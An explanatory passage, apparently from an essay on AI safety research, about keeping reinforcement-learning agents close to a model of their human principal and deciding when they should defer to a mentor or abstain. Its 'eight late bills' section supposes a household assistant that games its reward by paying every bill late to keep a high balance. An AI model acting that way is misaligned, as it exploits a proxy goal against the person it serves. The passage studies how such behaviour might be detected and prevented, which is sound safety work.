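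The method also has larger limitations. It requires the correct model of the person to be among the candidates, which is unrealistic for a human being, and nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they wouldn't rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

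Keeping an agent close to a model of a person also limits what it can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another points out that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps. This limit matters less for a household assistant, whose principal could do most of its tasks.

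### Newer work on when to ask

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) lets the agent maximize its reward but makes it wary of anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose much more than it could gain by trying something new. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

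If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to make the agent hand control to its mentor. The mentor only needs to know one safe action and doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. If L is large enough, the agent is also never the first to cause any event that is simple to describe, though each extra bit in the description doubles the L required. The agent avoids harmless new events too. No computer can run it exactly, and nobody has tested it in an experiment.

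*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a guarantee of high reward for an agent that can ask a mentor for help in settings where some mistakes are permanent. But Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a mentor can be expensive or unavailable, and studies an agent that does nothing when a situation looks too unfamiliar. Plaut assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is true of leaving an email unopened but not of leaving a boiler broken in winter.

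Training an agent to hold back can also interfere with the KL penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) finds that when an agent can decline to answer, the reward's training signal and the penalty's pull toward the base model can fade together. So a developer who adds an "ask" option can't assume the penalty will correct an agent that overuses it.

### Eight late bills

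A household assistant can combine actions that are each fairly normal for its principal into a plan the principal would never follow. Suppose the household has eight bills a month and the principal pays each one late 10% of the time. An assistant rewarded for a high balance pays all eight late. If the principal's delays are independent, the principal would do the same in one month out of 100 million.

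The assistant could measure each payment's surprise as −ln D(a), which is 2.3 nats for a late payment and 0.1 for one on time. If it asks only when a single payment exceeds 3 nats, it never asks. If it instead adds up the surprise of the month's payments and asks when the total would pass 10 nats, it asks before the fifth late payment. The person's own payments would average 2.6 nats a month and pass 10 about once in 190 years.

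A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly suggests that a language model's output should look normal both token by token and in summary. But it is hard to know what a normal month looks like. If the person delays every bill whenever money is short, eight late payments in one month may happen once every few years, and the total greatly overstates how strange they are. To learn this, the assistant has to compare whole months, and a year of records contains 96 bills but only 12 months.
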